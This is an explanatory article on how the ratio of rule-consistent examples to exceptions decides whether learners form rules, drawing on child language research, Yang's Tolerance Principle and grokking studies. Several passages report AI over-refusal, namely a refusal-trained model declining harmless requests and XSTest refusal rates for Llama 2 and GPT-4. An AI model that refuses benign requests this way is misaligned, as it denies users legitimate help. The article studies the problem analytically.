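# How the ratio of rule-consistent to exceptional examples decides whether trained behavior becomes a rule

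## What it means for a trained behavior to be a rule

People and machines both learn from examples, and those examples rarely all fit one pattern. A child learning English hears "walked", "jumped" and "played", but also "went". A language model, the kind of program behind chat assistants, trains on requests it should refuse and others it should answer, and some of these look alike but call for opposite responses. A learner may extract a rule from such examples and apply it to new cases, or it may memorize each answer separately. Linguists have studied this in children since the 1950s, and machine-learning researchers now study it in neural networks. Much of their work concerns the ratio of examples that follow the rule to examples that break it.

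In one example of refusal training, Kim and Kim (2026, *Refuse without Refusal*) trained Llama-3.1-8B, an open model from Meta, on 256 harmful requests with refusals and 1,024 ordinary instructions with helpful answers. When the refusals opened with a stock apology, the trained model declined to explain how to blow up a balloon as well as how to blow up a house. It complied with only 2% of the harmful requests in two test sets, but it properly answered only about 40% of the harmless requests with alarming wording in two other sets.

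A developer might respond by adding harmless lookalikes, with helpful answers, to the training set. *XSTest* (Röttger, Kirk and colleagues, 2023) contains 250 such requests, written to test models, along with 200 harmful ones for contrast. For example, asking how to kill a Python process (stop a running computer program) is harmless, though it resembles asking how to kill a person. Suppose a model trains on both kinds of request and is then asked for a letter that frightens an elderly relative into changing a will. This request is unlike any of the training examples and contains no violent word. Even a perfect score on those examples would not show whether the model will refuse, because that depends on what it learned from them.

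### Rule-consistent examples and exceptions

A training example is rule-consistent if its answer is the one the general rule gives, and an exception if the rule should apply but the answer differs. If the rule is "form the past tense with -ed", "walked" is rule-consistent and "went" is an exception.

An example is an exception only relative to some rule. A helpful answer about killing the Python process is an exception to the rule "refuse requests about killing or blowing things up", but not to the rule "refuse requests that would hurt someone", because that rule never covered it. Developers usually have the second rule in mind, but Kim and Kim's model behaved as if it had learned something closer to the first. Röttger and colleagues found the same tendency in the models they tested and attributed it to oversensitivity to certain words and phrases. The resulting error is called over-refusal,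 which means refusing a harmless request, often because it resembles a harmful one.

Linguists also separate types from tokens. A type is a distinct item, such as one verb, and a token is one occurrence of it. A child who hears "went" five hundred times has heard five hundred tokens but only one exceptional type. Similarly, a refusal that appears a hundred times in a training file is a hundred tokens of one type. Types are harder to count in training files, though, because two paraphrases of one request might count as one type or two.

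### New items as the test

Memorization means storing the answers to individual training examples in a way that does not help with new ones. A productive rule is one that the learner applies to items it has never seen. In *A User's Guide to the Tolerance Principle*, the linguist Charles Yang writes that a learner without a productive rule "lexicalizes" the items it knows and does not generalize beyond them. His principle is a hypothesis about exactly how many exceptions a rule can tolerate.

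Behavior on familiar items can look the same whether it comes from a rule or from memory. A child who says "witches" may have a rule for plurals or may remember the word. Jean Berko used invented words to separate the two in *The Child's Learning of English Morphology* (1958). She showed children between four and seven a picture of a bird-like creature, told them it was a "wug", then showed them two and had them complete a sentence with the plural. 91% of the children said "wugs", a word they could not have heard before.

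Her less famous results show that children can remember a plural without having a rule for forming it. The same proportion of children, 91%, gave "glasses" as the plural of "glass", but only 36% could say "tasses" when she showed them a "tass". Most of the others repeated "tass" as though it were already plural. Older children had memorized more plurals but were hardly better at applying the rule to new words of that shape. Between preschool and first grade, the share who knew "glasses" rose from 75% to 99%, while the share who could form "tasses" went from 28% to 39%, a difference too small to be statistically significant.

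### Four outcomes

A learner trained on examples that follow a rule and some that break it can end up in at least four states. Telling these states apart requires more than one kind of test item.

| What the learner has | New item in the usual context | New item in a different context | Exception from training |
|---|---|---|---|
| A general rule with listed exceptions | Rule's answer | Rule's answer | Exceptional answer |
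| A bare list | No reliable answer | No reliable answer | Exceptional answer |
| A rule limited to some contexts | Rule's answer | Some other answer | Usually the exceptional answer |
| A rule applied even to the exceptions | Rule's answer | Rule's answer | Rule's answer |

Competent English speakers know a general rule for the past tense and a list of exceptions. They say "jumped" and "went", and they add -ed to a verb coined last week. Neural networks can also learn a rule together with its exceptions. Farné, Boncoraglio and Zdeborová (2026), in *The Rules-and-Facts Model for Simultaneous Generalization and Memorization in Neural Networks*, trained networks to tell cats from dogs, but 1,228 of the 6,144 training images were cars with arbitrary labels. They tested the networks separately on new cats and dogs and on recall of the car labels. In a four-layer network, the version with the lowest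 error on new animals still gave every car its arbitrary label. However, cars look nothing like cats or dogs, so the network could probably distinguish these exceptions more easily than if some of the cats had been given arbitrary labels.

A model that had only memorized a list of requests to refuse would turn down the harmful requests from its training set and answer most others, however dangerous. A rule limited to some contexts is harder to spot, because tests within those contexts don't reveal the limit. The children in Berko's study had such a rule for plurals. They usually added an -s or -z sound to new nouns correctly, but most added nothing after hissing sounds like the one at the end of "tass".

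Overgeneralization is applying the rule to a case that the training data marks as an exception. One child in Berko's study heard her say by mistake that a bell "rang", and still answered that it "ringed". She corrected him, and he said "ringed" again. He may never have memorized "rang", which only 17% of the children could produce, so his error doesn't necessarily show that the rule was unusually strong. Refusing to discuss balloons is strictly a different error, since Kim and Kim chose their ordinary instructions at random and did not deliberately include lookalikes. It would be overgeneralization if the training data had contained the balloon question with a helpful answer.

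### Scattered exceptions and exceptions that share a cue

A learner can form a second rule from exceptions that share a feature, such as a topic, a format or a sound. Scattered exceptions have no such feature, so the learner can only memorize them one by one. The plural "oxen" is a scattered exception, because no other common English noun ending in -ox forms its plural with -en.

Nearly every English verb that ends in -ing, such as "sing", "ring" or "cling", has an irregular past. When Berko asked twelve adults for the past tense of the invented verb "gling", 75% said "glang" or "glung", extending the irregular pattern to a new word. By Berko's count, there are only about ten irregular -ing verbs, while some nineteen verbs, like "cut" and "bet", do not change in the past. Yet no adult left the invented verb "mot" unchanged. Berko attributed the difference to consistency, since -ing almost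 always signals an irregular past, whereas a final -t is a poor guide because "pat" becomes "patted". Twelve college graduates are a small sample, but the comparison suggests that the reliability of a cue matters more than the number of examples. Almost none of the children Berko tested said "glang", as one would expect if most of them did not yet know "rang".

Harmless requests that look harmful can share cues too. Röttger and colleagues sorted theirs into ten types of 25 requests each, including words with two meanings, violent words with harmless targets (killing weeds) and violence inside games or sports. A model trained on many answered questions about video games might learn that violence in a game is fine. It would then answer new questions about games but be no more likely to answer ones about balloons. Refusal rates in 2023 models did vary by type. Llama 2, with Meta's original system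 prompt, fully refused 24 of the 25 requests about games, sports and similar settings, but only three of the 25 about the details of public figures and institutions. GPT-4 fully refused none of the requests about games and similar settings, but 13 of the 25 about the private details of fictional characters. Nobody outside the companies knows which training examples produced these patterns.

### Share, number and variety

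"The ratio of exceptions" can refer to three easily confused quantities: the share of exceptions in the data, their absolute number, and the number of distinct rule-consistent examples. In a training set of 1,000 distinct examples, of which 100 are exceptions, these are 10%, 100, and 900.

- Doubling the set with fresh material of both kinds keeps the share at 10%, but the learner now has 200 exceptions to memorize and 1,800 illustrations of the rule.
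- Adding 900 new rule-consistent examples cuts the share to about 5% and leaves the exceptions as they were.
- Showing the original 900 twice also cuts the share to about 5% if one counts tokens, but the learner has seen no new type.

When all the examples are distinct, the numbers of rule-consistent examples and exceptions determine the share of exceptions, so no experiment can change just one of these three quantities. A researcher who keeps the total at 1,000 and raises the share of exceptions from 10% to 20% adds 100 exceptions and removes 100 rule-consistent examples. If the learner then fails to form a rule, either change could be responsible.

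The count of rule-consistent and exceptional examples also depends on what the rule covers. Refusals made up a fifth of Kim and Kim's training set, but the other four fifths were not exceptions to a rule about harm, because most ordinary instructions have nothing to do with harm.

### How a network learns

A neural network passes its input through layers of simple units, connected by links whose strengths are called weights. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an algorithm adjusts these weights during training when the network makes mistakes. Usually, the algorithm measures the network's error on a batch of examples, then changes each weight slightly in the direction that reduces the error. Each such round is called a step. Researchers keep some examples out of training to test whether the network applies what it learned to new cases, as the wug test does with children.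 In its basic form, the training procedure penalizes only wrong answers on the training examples. The network can avoid that penalty by learning a rule with a list of exceptions or by memorizing every answer, so something besides the training answers must determine which it learns.

Developers train language models in stages. In pre-training, the network learns to predict what comes next in an enormous quantity of text. Post-training is all the training that turns this model into an assistant. It includes reinforcement learning, which gives positive feedback for desirable outputs and negative feedback for undesirable ones, and fine-tuning, which trains the model further on a smaller, chosen dataset. Before fine-tuning starts, the model has already been trained on text that uses "blow up" in many senses, so a given ratio of examples may affect it differently than it would affect a network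 that starts with random weights. Kim and Kim used models that had only been pre-trained because earlier training in following instructions could have obscured the effect of their own examples.

Weight decay is a training penalty on large weights, so it favors solutions with smaller ones. *Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity* (Han, Bordt and colleagues, 2026) describes a common version that subtracts γλw from each weight w at every step, where γ is the learning rate (the size of the steps) and λ is the strength of the decay. With γ = 0.001 and λ = 1, a weight loses a thousandth of its size per step unless the training examples keep pushing it back up. Researchers long valued the method as a guard against memorization in networks trained on the same data many times. Large language models are often trained on most of their pre-training text only once, and Han and colleagues note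 that weight decay then matters mainly for keeping training stable. They also found that raising λ above the customary 0.1 reduced overfitting and left models better able to learn from later fine-tuning. Still, a result about weight decay in a small network trained on a small dataset may not carry over to a chat assistant.

The best-known case of a list turning into a rule comes from a small transformer, the type of network behind current language models. *Grokking* (Power, Burda and colleagues, 2022) was the first paper to report grokking, a network's late jump from memorizing its training data to answering unseen cases correctly. The transformer was trained on arithmetic modulo 97, in which numbers wrap around after 96 as the hours on a clock wrap around after 12. One divided by two is then 49, because twice 49 is 98, which wraps around to 1. The network received every number as an unrelated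 symbol, so it had to learn the system from the equations alone.

In the most striking run, the network trained on half of all the division equations and got nearly all of them right before step 1,000. On the other half, it barely improved until about step 100,000 and came close to perfect only near step 1,000,000. Anyone who tested it at step 10,000 would have concluded that it had only memorized the training equations and would never learn the rule.

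Power and colleagues had switched weight decay off in that run to show how late the jump can come. On another task, weight decay more than halved the data the network needed, compared with most other adjustments they tried. When they trained the network on 25% to 30% of that task's table, each percentage point they removed lengthened the median wait before the jump by 40% to 50%. The delay largely disappeared when data was plentiful. The network could also learn an operation that divides when the second number is odd and subtracts when it is even, in effect two rules with a cue to choose between them.

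Grokking also occurs outside arithmetic. *Omnigrok* (Liu, Michaud and Tegmark, 2022) induced it on images, language and molecules, and *Grokking Beyond Neural Networks* (Miller, O'Neill and Bui, 2023) found it in linear regression and other methods without neural networks. The original arithmetic experiments bear on the question of ratios because every equation in them was correct. Even with no exceptions, the network could spend most of its training with the examples memorized but the rule not yet learned. For one operation, x³ + xy² + y, it never learned the rule in the time allowed, even when it trained on 95% of the table.

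## Why a rule might tolerate only so many exceptions

The arithmetic that Power and colleagues gave their network had no exceptions, but most rules of a language have some. English-speaking children learn to add -ed even though many of the verbs they hear most often, such as "go", "see" and "say", form the past tense in other ways. According to Yang's Tolerance Principle, a rule that could apply to N items is productive only if it has at most N/ln N exceptions, where ln is the natural logarithm. For 100 verbs, the limit is 21.

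The principle counts types, not tokens, and it is all-or-nothing, which *Tolerance Principle and Small Language Model Learning* (2026) calls "quantal." A rule that covers 100 verbs is fully productive with 21 exceptions and not productive at all with 22.

### How long it takes to find a form

*The Price of Linguistic Productivity* (Yang, 2016) derives the limit from a theory of how speakers find the right form of a word. Before adding -ed to "walk", a speaker must check that "walk" is not irregular. Linguists call this precedence of specific exceptions over the general rule the Elsewhere Condition. Yang assumes that speakers actually go through the exceptions one at a time, from most to least frequent.

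Suppose a child's only irregular verbs are "go", "say" and "see", from most to least frequent. Finding "went" takes one step and finding "saw" takes three. "Walked" and every other regular past tense also take three, because the child applies the rule only after rejecting all three exceptions. A child without a rule would keep all verbs in one list, also ordered by frequency, and the fortieth verb would take forty steps.

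To compare the two arrangements, Yang assumes that word frequencies follow Zipf's law, under which a word's frequency is inversely proportional to its rank. The second most common word occurs half as often as the most common, and the third occurs one-third as often. Among N words, the word at rank r makes up 1/(r × H_N) of all occurrences, where H_N is the N-th harmonic number, 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/N. For 100 words, H_N is about 5.19, so the most common word accounts for 19% of occurrences and the rarest for 0.2%.

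In the full list, the word at rank r takes r steps to find, so it adds r × 1/(r × H_N), or 1/H_N, to the average. Every word adds the same amount because rarer words take longer to find but come up proportionally less often. The average for all N words is therefore N/H_N, which is 19.3 steps for 100 words.

Suppose a rule has e exceptions, scattered at random through the frequency ranking. The exceptions then make up about e/N of all occurrences. They form a list of their own, and finding one takes e/H_e steps on average. Every other word takes e steps, so the overall average is (e/N)(e/H_e) + (1 − e/N)e.

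Yang's hypothesis is that the learner adopts whichever arrangement is faster. With 100 verbs, the averages are as follows.

| Exceptions | Steps with a rule | Steps with a full list |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 4.9 | 19.3 |
| 10 | 9.3 | 19.3 |
| 21 | 17.8 | 19.3 |
| 23 | 19.1 | 19.3 |
| 24 | 19.8 | 19.3 |
| 50 | 30.6 | 19.3 |

A rule saves time on rare regular verbs, which would otherwise sit far down the full list. It adds time on common regular verbs, because the speaker has to reject every exception, even the rarest, before reaching them. With 24 exceptions, the rule adds more time than it saves.

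### From the exact crossing to the formula

The exact crossing for 100 verbs is at 23.24 exceptions, as Ma, Chodorow and Valian (2022), in *Intolerant Data*, calculated, whereas N/ln N gives 21.71. The difference comes from two simplifications. Yang first replaces the harmonic numbers with natural logarithms, which are somewhat smaller (ln 100 is 4.61). Dividing both costs by N and writing x for e/N, the share of exceptions, then gives this condition for the break-even point:

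x²/ln e + x − x² = 1/ln N

Solving this equation for 100 verbs would give a limit of almost 27. Yang and the mathematician Sam Gutmann instead tried x = 1/ln N. The two sides then differ by slightly less than 1/(ln N)², which approaches zero as N grows, so they accepted e = N/ln N as the solution. The simplifications cause errors in opposite directions, which mostly cancel out. For 10 and 1,000 items, Ma and colleagues give the exact crossings as 4.53 and 152.77, while the formula gives 4.34 and 144.76. They question whether the formula is a proper approximation, but it is off by at most 7% in these three cases.

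The share of exceptions that a rule can tolerate is 1/ln N, so it falls as the number of items rises.

| Items | Most exceptions allowed | Share |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 4 | 40% |
| 50 | 12 | 24% |
| 100 | 21 | 21% |
| 500 | 80 | 16% |
| 1,000 | 144 | 14.4% |
| 5,000 | 587 | 11.7% |

If the principle is right, no single ratio of exceptions determines whether learners form a rule or memorize a list. A rule with 20% exceptions would be productive for a learner who knows 100 relevant words and unproductive for one who knows 500. Yang suggests this may help explain why children, with their small vocabularies, learn languages better than adults do.

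### The English past tense

In five million words of speech addressed to North American children, Yang found 1,022 verbs in the past tense, of which 127 were irregular. The limit for 1,022 verbs is 147 exceptions, so -ed is within the limit by 20.

A child's first verbs are less favorable to a rule, since 54 of the 100 most frequent verbs in such speech are irregular. A child who knew only those 100 would have more than twice the permitted number of exceptions, and would need to learn many more regular verbs before -ed became productive. This could explain why children start to make errors like "goed" only after a period of using irregular verbs correctly. Researchers recorded the speech of a boy known as Adam over several years, and he made no such error until shortly before his third birthday, when he asked "What dat feeled like?"

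The recordings themselves fit the principle poorly. Ma and colleagues counted the verbs that eight children had used by the time of their first such error, and only one child's irregular verbs were within the limit. But they acknowledge that the recordings may contain only a small part of what each child knew.

The past tense is weak evidence for the exact formula. Only 12% of the verbs are exceptions, so the rule would also meet a fixed limit of 15% or a simple majority requirement. Yang concedes that observing natural languages may never reveal the threshold, because the number of exceptions to a given rule may be far above or below it.

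### Items the learner has not heard

A child who hears "went" has evidence that "go" is an exception, but often there is no such evidence. English speakers say "I gave the museum a painting" but not "I donated the museum a painting". Hardly any child is told this; they just never hear "donate" used that way.

Yang covers these cases with the Sufficiency Principle. If a rule could apply to N items and the learner has heard M of them follow it, the learner extends the rule to the rest only if N − M is within the same limit, N/ln N. In *A User's Defense of the Tolerance Principle*, Yang (2023) gives the example of ten new species on an island, seven of which are known to eat plants. The other three are within the limit of 4.3, so a learner who followed the principle would assume they eat plants too. If only five were known to eat plants, the learner would assume nothing about the other five.

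A learner can decline to form a rule without concluding that the unheard forms are wrong. On Yang's account, adults reject "goed" because they know "went", but they avoid "donated the museum a painting" because they are unsure of it.

He applied this to verbs that, like "give", describe causing someone to have something. He ranked them by frequency in a large corpus of spoken American English and estimated which ones a learner would hear with two objects, as in "gave the museum a painting".

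| Most frequent verbs | Heard with two objects | Not heard with two objects | Limit | Productive? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9 | 1 | 4.3 | Yes |
| 20 | 17 | 3 | 6.7 | Yes |
| 30 | 26 | 4 | 8.8 | Yes |
| 40 | 30 | 10 | 10.8 | Yes |
| 50 | 34 | 16 | 12.8 | No |
| 60 | 39 | 21 | 14.7 | No |

A young child who knows the 40 most common verbs would have a productive rule, which would explain errors such as "I said her no". At 50 verbs, the child would lose the rule and have to go back to memorizing which verbs allow the pattern. This case is more telling than the past tense because 34 of the 50 verbs still follow the rule, so a learner who went by the majority would keep making the errors. However, the table reconstructs a typical vocabulary and does not record any real child's. The result at 40 verbs is also fragile, because the rule would fail if one more of the 40 were an exception.

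### Rules for smaller classes

Yang proposes that when a rule fails over a whole set of items, the learner divides the set and applies the same test to each part. His list has 92 verbs of giving and telling, and too few of them allow two objects for a rule to cover the whole list. Of the 50 verbs with one syllable, 42 allow two objects and eight do not, which is within the limit of 12.8 exceptions. Only ten of the 42 longer verbs allow two objects. The learner can therefore form a rule for the short verbs and memorize the ten longer verbs that also allow two objects.

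The same procedure can make a rule productive even when it covers very few words. In a sample of about 450 common German nouns, the most frequent plural ending accounts for less than 38%, so no ending comes close to qualifying as a general rule. The ending -s accounts for only 13 nouns, yet German speakers readily apply it to new words such as "iPhone". Yang argues that a noun's gender and final sounds predict most of the other endings. Once the learner has rules for those classes, the nouns in them no longer count as exceptions to -s.

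Belth, Payne and colleagues, including Yang, turned this procedure into a computer program in *The Greedy and Recursive Search for Morphological Productivity* (2021). The program tests whether the most common ending in a set of words passes the Tolerance Principle. If it does, the program adopts that ending as a rule and memorizes the exceptions. If not, it splits the words by whichever feature picks out the group with the most uniform endings, then repeats the test on both parts. If no features are left to split on, it memorizes the words.

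Belth and colleagues ran the program on simulated vocabularies of different sizes. It learned the English plural -s and the verb ending -ing from only 50 words, but it needed about 500 to learn the past tense reliably. Children learn them in the same order. From 442 German nouns, the program found rules for all the main plural endings, with -s used when no other rule applied. Only eight of those nouns had the -s ending, and when the researchers gave the program samples of 400 nouns, it learned -s in only about a fifth of the runs.

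Under this theory, scattered exceptions always count against the rule. Exceptions that share a cue may instead form a class with its own rule, and then they no longer count against the general rule. A large share of exceptions could therefore be harmless if the learner notices what they have in common.

The test becomes very permissive in small classes. For five words the limit is 3.1 exceptions, so a pattern that covers two of the words and a competing pattern that covers the other three would both pass. Belth and colleagues avoid this conflict by testing only the most common ending. Yang uses the leniency to explain a rare childhood error. A child who knows only "sing", "ring" and "bring" has one exception, "bring", among three verbs, which is few enough for a temporary rule that produces "brang".

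Yang maintains that no irregular pattern is productive in modern adult English. Yet most adults in Berko's study gave "glang" or "glung" as the past tense of "gling". Yang attributes such answers to the artificial task, since real new verbs such as "bling" have taken -ed. If so, the wug test is a less reliable sign of a productive rule in adults than in children. The linguist Vsevolod Kapatsinski instead argues from experiments with adults that productivity comes in degrees. Yang replies that adults tend to reproduce the proportions they hear, while children form all-or-nothing rules.

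### Evidence for the search

Kapatsinski and two other critics, Eva Wittenberg and Ray Jackendoff, doubt that speakers search a list at all, because the brain processes information in parallel. Yang replies that a parallel brain can still work in sequence, as when someone recites the digits of pi. He also cites reaction times for almost 40,000 words, which a word's rank predicts better than its raw frequency does. But psychologists usually use the logarithm of frequency, which comes much closer to rank as a predictor. For 97 irregular past tenses, Yang found that reaction time had a correlation of 0.67 with rank and 0.64 with log frequency. A difference this small hardly establishes that speakers search a list one item at a time.

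Better evidence comes from German, where the regular and irregular endings of past participles are about equally common, so researchers can compare regular and irregular verbs of similar frequency. In an experiment by Elisabeth Fleischhauer and Harald Clahsen, adults produced common irregular participles 37 milliseconds faster than regular ones, and children produced them 105 milliseconds faster. We would expect this if speakers check the exceptions before applying the rule, though Yang himself calls the direct evidence tentative.

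He measures efficiency in time rather than storage because nobody knows how much space a word or a rule takes up in the brain. In artificial networks, researchers can measure something closer to storage. They use that kind of comparison to explain the critical dataset size, which is the number of training examples at which a general solution becomes more efficient for a network than memorizing.

### Word frequencies

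*Deriving Dynamical Systems for Language Based on the Tolerance Principle* (Alves, 2022) separates three versions of the principle. The most basic is only that learners choose the faster arrangement. The second adds Zipf's law, which lets the search times be compared using harmonic numbers. The third also assumes a large N, which gives N/ln N. Evidence for this last formula therefore does not necessarily support the theory about search time.

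The assumption of large N matters little. In the full comparison for nine items, a rule with four exceptions takes 3.08 steps and a list takes 3.18, so the limit is four. The logarithm also gives four, the number that fits children's behavior. Yang worries that the exact harmonic number gives three, but he gets that figure by putting the harmonic number into the simplified formula.

The frequencies of the exceptions matter much more. Ma and colleagues considered ten words, seven of them exceptions, for which a full list takes 3.42 steps. They calculated that a rule takes 3.29 steps if the regular words rank second, fifth and sixth in frequency, and 3.77 if they rank last, so the same number of exceptions could either produce a rule or not. But they divided each exception's frequency by the total for all ten words, then mistakenly multiplied by 0.7 to account for the exceptions' share, which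 the division had already done. Without the extra multiplication, and with the regular words also weighted by their actual frequencies, the results are about 3.78 and 3.20 steps, respectively. Frequency still affects whether a rule is faster than a list, but in the opposite direction from their calculation, with the rule slower when the regular words are common and faster when they are rare.

In the extreme case where every exception is more common than every regular word, exceptions take as long to find with a rule as without one, and the rule saves time on nearly all the regular words. Using the rule would be faster even if 98 of 100 words were exceptions. The limit can therefore disappear altogether, although Yang argues that concentrating exceptions in the more frequent half of the vocabulary would hardly change it.

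It also disappears when all words are equally frequent, since no common word then has to come after a rare one. Ma and colleagues suggest recalculating the search times with equal frequencies to remove the influence of rank, but a rule would then be faster than a list for any number of exceptions. Yang reports that infants who heard 16 equally frequent items generalized a pattern with 5 exceptions but not one with 6. The formula predicts this result, since its limit for 16 items is 5.77 exceptions, but the search-time theory predicts a rule in both cases, at 4.4 and 5.1 steps against 8.5 for a list.

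Yang acknowledges that the principle works better than its assumptions justify, and that he does not know why. One of his guesses is that children ignore word frequencies and only count how many items follow the rule and how many do not. If so, the formula would still hold, but search time would no longer explain where it comes from.

### What counts as an item

Goldberg (2018), in *The sufficiency principle hyperinflates the price of productivity*, objects that the Sufficiency Principle demands far too much evidence. Even if there were no exceptions, a speaker who knows 1,000 nouns and names that could follow "pre-", as in "pre-Watergate", would need to hear about 855 of them with the prefix before using it freely. The speaker would also have to remember every word heard with the prefix to keep count, although a rule is supposed to make such a long list unnecessary. Goldberg proposes instead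 that speakers generalize from similar uses they remember, unless a conventional expression already has the intended meaning, as when "youngness" sounds wrong because "youth" exists.

Yang replies that knowing a noun does not make it count toward every rule that could apply to it. Verbs count toward -ed only once the child has heard them in the past tense, and "truck" and "milk" do not count toward "pre-" at all. This excludes the 855 nouns but leaves unclear which words do count. If only words already heard with "pre-" count, they all follow the rule, so the rule always passes the test. The standard is clearer for verbs of giving, because "donate" occurs with "to" and so has had a chance to appear with two objects.

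The result also depends on when the learner stops counting. Yang doubts that anyone can keep track of large numbers, and suggests that learners settle a rule permanently after at most a few hundred items. Without a stopping point, a rule would need an ever larger share of supporting examples as vocabulary grew. But the formula doesn't determine where that point is. In the table of giving verbs, a child who stopped counting at 40 verbs would keep saying "I said her no" into adulthood.

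## Why a neural network might prefer a rule to a list

Yang's limit depends on search time, but a neural network does not search a list. It passes every input through the same layers, so a memorized answer takes as long to produce as one that follows from a rule. If training still favors rules, there must be another reason. In *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency*, Varma, Shah and colleagues (2023) propose that the reason is the size of the weights each kind of answer requires.

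### Confidence and its cost

A network that chooses among possible answers gives each one a score, called a logit, and picks the highest. The further the right answer's logit stands above the rest, the more confident the network is. The usual measure of training error keeps falling as confidence grows, even when every answer is already right, so training keeps pushing the logits apart. That generally takes larger weights. Weight decay pushes the other way, and training settles where the two forces balance. The quantity that training reduces is

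training error + (λ/2) × ‖θ‖²

where λ is the strength of weight decay and ‖θ‖ is the weight norm, the square root of the sum of all the squared weights.

Varma and colleagues use "circuit" to mean a mechanism inside the network that turns inputs into logits. One network can contain a circuit that has memorized the training answers and another that computes them by a general method. A circuit is efficient if it produces large logits from small weights. Training strengthens the more efficient circuit and weakens the other, because the more efficient one gives more confidence for the same penalty on weight size.

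The theory explains grokking only if the memorizing circuit is also faster to learn. The network relies on that circuit at first, while the general circuit slowly grows and takes over. Varma and colleagues tested this in a simulation with two ready-made circuits. When the general circuit was more efficient but slower to learn, the error on new examples fell late, as in grokking. The error never fell when the general circuit was less efficient, and it fell without delay when both circuits were learned at the same speed.

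Networks can sometimes learn a rule faster than they can memorize examples. In *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?*, Song and Ye (2026) timed transformers of many sizes on modular division and on random answers, which a network can only memorize. Small transformers memorized slowly and learned the rule without memorizing first, even when they had room to memorize the whole training set. Larger ones memorized first and learned the rule later, a pattern called grokking. Across ten versions of the task, the size at which memorizing became faster than learning the rule closely tracked the size at which grokking became consistent, though it overestimated that size by about 48%.

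### The critical dataset size

A memorizing circuit becomes less efficient as the training set grows, because it has to change for nearly every new example. A general circuit already gives the right answer to a new equation, so it needs no extra weight. Suppose that, for a given level of confidence, the general circuit incurs a penalty of 100 units and the memorizing circuit incurs one unit for every ten examples. The memorizing circuit's penalty is then 50 units for 500 examples and 200 units for 2,000. The two circuits have equal penalties at 1,000 examples, which is the critical dataset size.

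The critical size that Varma and colleagues describe is a number of training examples, not a ratio of rule-consistent examples to exceptions. According to them, a network trained on fewer examples memorizes them, even though every example follows the rule. Under the Tolerance Principle, by contrast, a rule without exceptions is productive however few items the learner knows.

They tested the theory mainly on addition modulo 113, which has 12,769 possible equations. Neel Nanda and colleagues had already worked out the general method that small transformers learn for this task. The network represents each number as a rotation around a circle, combines the two rotations, and gets the answer from the final position.

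Varma and colleagues measured memorizing and the general method separately. They trained some networks on random answers, which can only be memorized, and others on large training sets, where they checked that the rotations accounted for over 95% of the logits. As the training set grew, the memorizing networks needed larger weights to reach the same level of confidence, and the general ones did not. Efficiency also varied widely with the random starting weights, and some memorizing networks were more efficient than some general ones.

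### Losing a rule and half-learning it

The theory predicts that a network that has learned the rule will lose it if training continues on fewer examples than the critical size, because memorizing becomes the more efficient solution again. Varma and colleagues call this "ungrokking". They trained networks on all 12,769 equations until every answer was right, then continued training them on subsets of 390 to 1,494 equations. On the smallest subsets, the networks still answered the training equations perfectly but got almost all the others wrong.

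The networks lost the rule even though their training data contained no exceptions to it. Accuracy dropped steeply, at the same subset size for every strength of weight decay. The theory predicts this, because stronger weight decay increases the penalty on both circuits alike. Most of the nine other tasks gave the same result. However, the networks trained on the small subsets for a very long time (100,000 steps for the other tasks), so a short round of fine-tuning might not have this effect.

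Near the critical size, where the two circuits are about equally efficient, a network might end up with a mixture of both. Varma and colleagues looked for such cases in 200 runs with 1,500 to 2,050 equations each. At least six runs ended with partial generalization, including one that answered 83% of unseen equations correctly. Other runs paused at partial generalization but did not end there. One run with 1,532 equations stayed at about 55% for ten million passes through its training data before it reached 100%. The theory allowed for partial generalization but did not require it, so these runs are weaker evidence for the theory than the loss of the rule is.

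The run with 1,532 equations, 12% of the table, also shows how little data a network can need. If the Sufficiency Principle applied to the full table, a learner would have to see 11,419 equations, or 89%, before extending the rule to the rest.

The critical size depended on a network's history, because keeping a rule took less data than learning it. Starting from random weights, one network had to train on about 2,000 equations to reach 70% accuracy on the rest. Networks that had already learned the rule kept that accuracy when trained on only 800 to 1,000. Varma and colleagues acknowledge that a single critical size is "an oversimplified concept".

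### Where later work agrees and disagrees

*Unified View of Grokking, Double Descent and Emergent Abilities* (Huang, Hu and colleagues, 2024) also found partial generalization near the threshold, and showed that the threshold depends on network size. Networks with a width of 32 needed about 4,000 equations to learn addition modulo 113 almost perfectly, while networks with a width of 64 needed about 3,000.

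Singh, Belilovsky and Aljundi (2025), in *When Data Falls Short*, put the threshold at 25% of the table, because their networks never learned the rule from that amount or less. But their runs lasted at most 30,000 iterations, and Varma and colleagues' run on 12% of the table took about 18 million passes to reach perfect accuracy. The 25% threshold may therefore be due as much to short training as to too little data.

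Singh and colleagues also got a network to learn the rule from less data than the threshold. They took a network that had learned addition modulo 113 and trained a second network on addition modulo 107, partly to imitate the first one's output probabilities. The second network learned the rule from 20% of its equations, even without weight decay. The amount of data a network needs to learn a rule therefore depends on what else the training signal contains.

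The role of weight decay is more disputed. Kataria (2026), in *Quantifying the Memorization-to-Generalization Transition*, trained networks on modular arithmetic in 384 configurations. Nearly all those with a weight decay of 1.0 or more learned the rule within 150,000 steps, but fewer than 60% of those with 0.1 did. Kataria conjectures that below about 1.0, memorization is stable however long training lasts. The runs do not establish this, because many networks with weak decay did learn the rule. The wait before networks learned the rule also grew steadily longer as weight decay fell, so the others may have needed more training. Doubling the data cut this wait to about a quarter, while doubling the network's width shortened it by only about a sixth.

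Too much weight decay prevents learning altogether. *Grokking Is Conditional and Fragile* (2026) reports on networks with only about 12,000 weights, trained on addition modulo 10. Without weight decay, 20% of runs found the rule. That share rose to 90% at a strength of 0.1 and fell to zero at 1.0.

Those successes without weight decay are a problem for the theory, as is the most striking run by Power and colleagues, which also used none. Varma and colleagues concede that their explanation is incomplete and suggest that gradient descent alone, the procedure that adjusts the weights, has a similar but weaker effect. But *Two Speeds of Learning* (2026) cites experiments in which the weight norm rose while the network was learning the rule, and concludes that a falling norm is neither necessary for grokking nor a reliable sign of it.

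In *Grokking Beyond the Euclidean Norm of Model Parameters*, Notsawo, Dumas and Rabusseau (2025) replaced weight decay with other penalties, including one that favors solutions in which many weights are zero and another that favors weight matrices with a simple structure. Both produced grokking on modular addition, and the weight norm could grow even as the networks generalized. This suggests a broader version of the theory, in which a network learns a rule instead of a list if the rule incurs a smaller penalty, whatever property the training penalizes.

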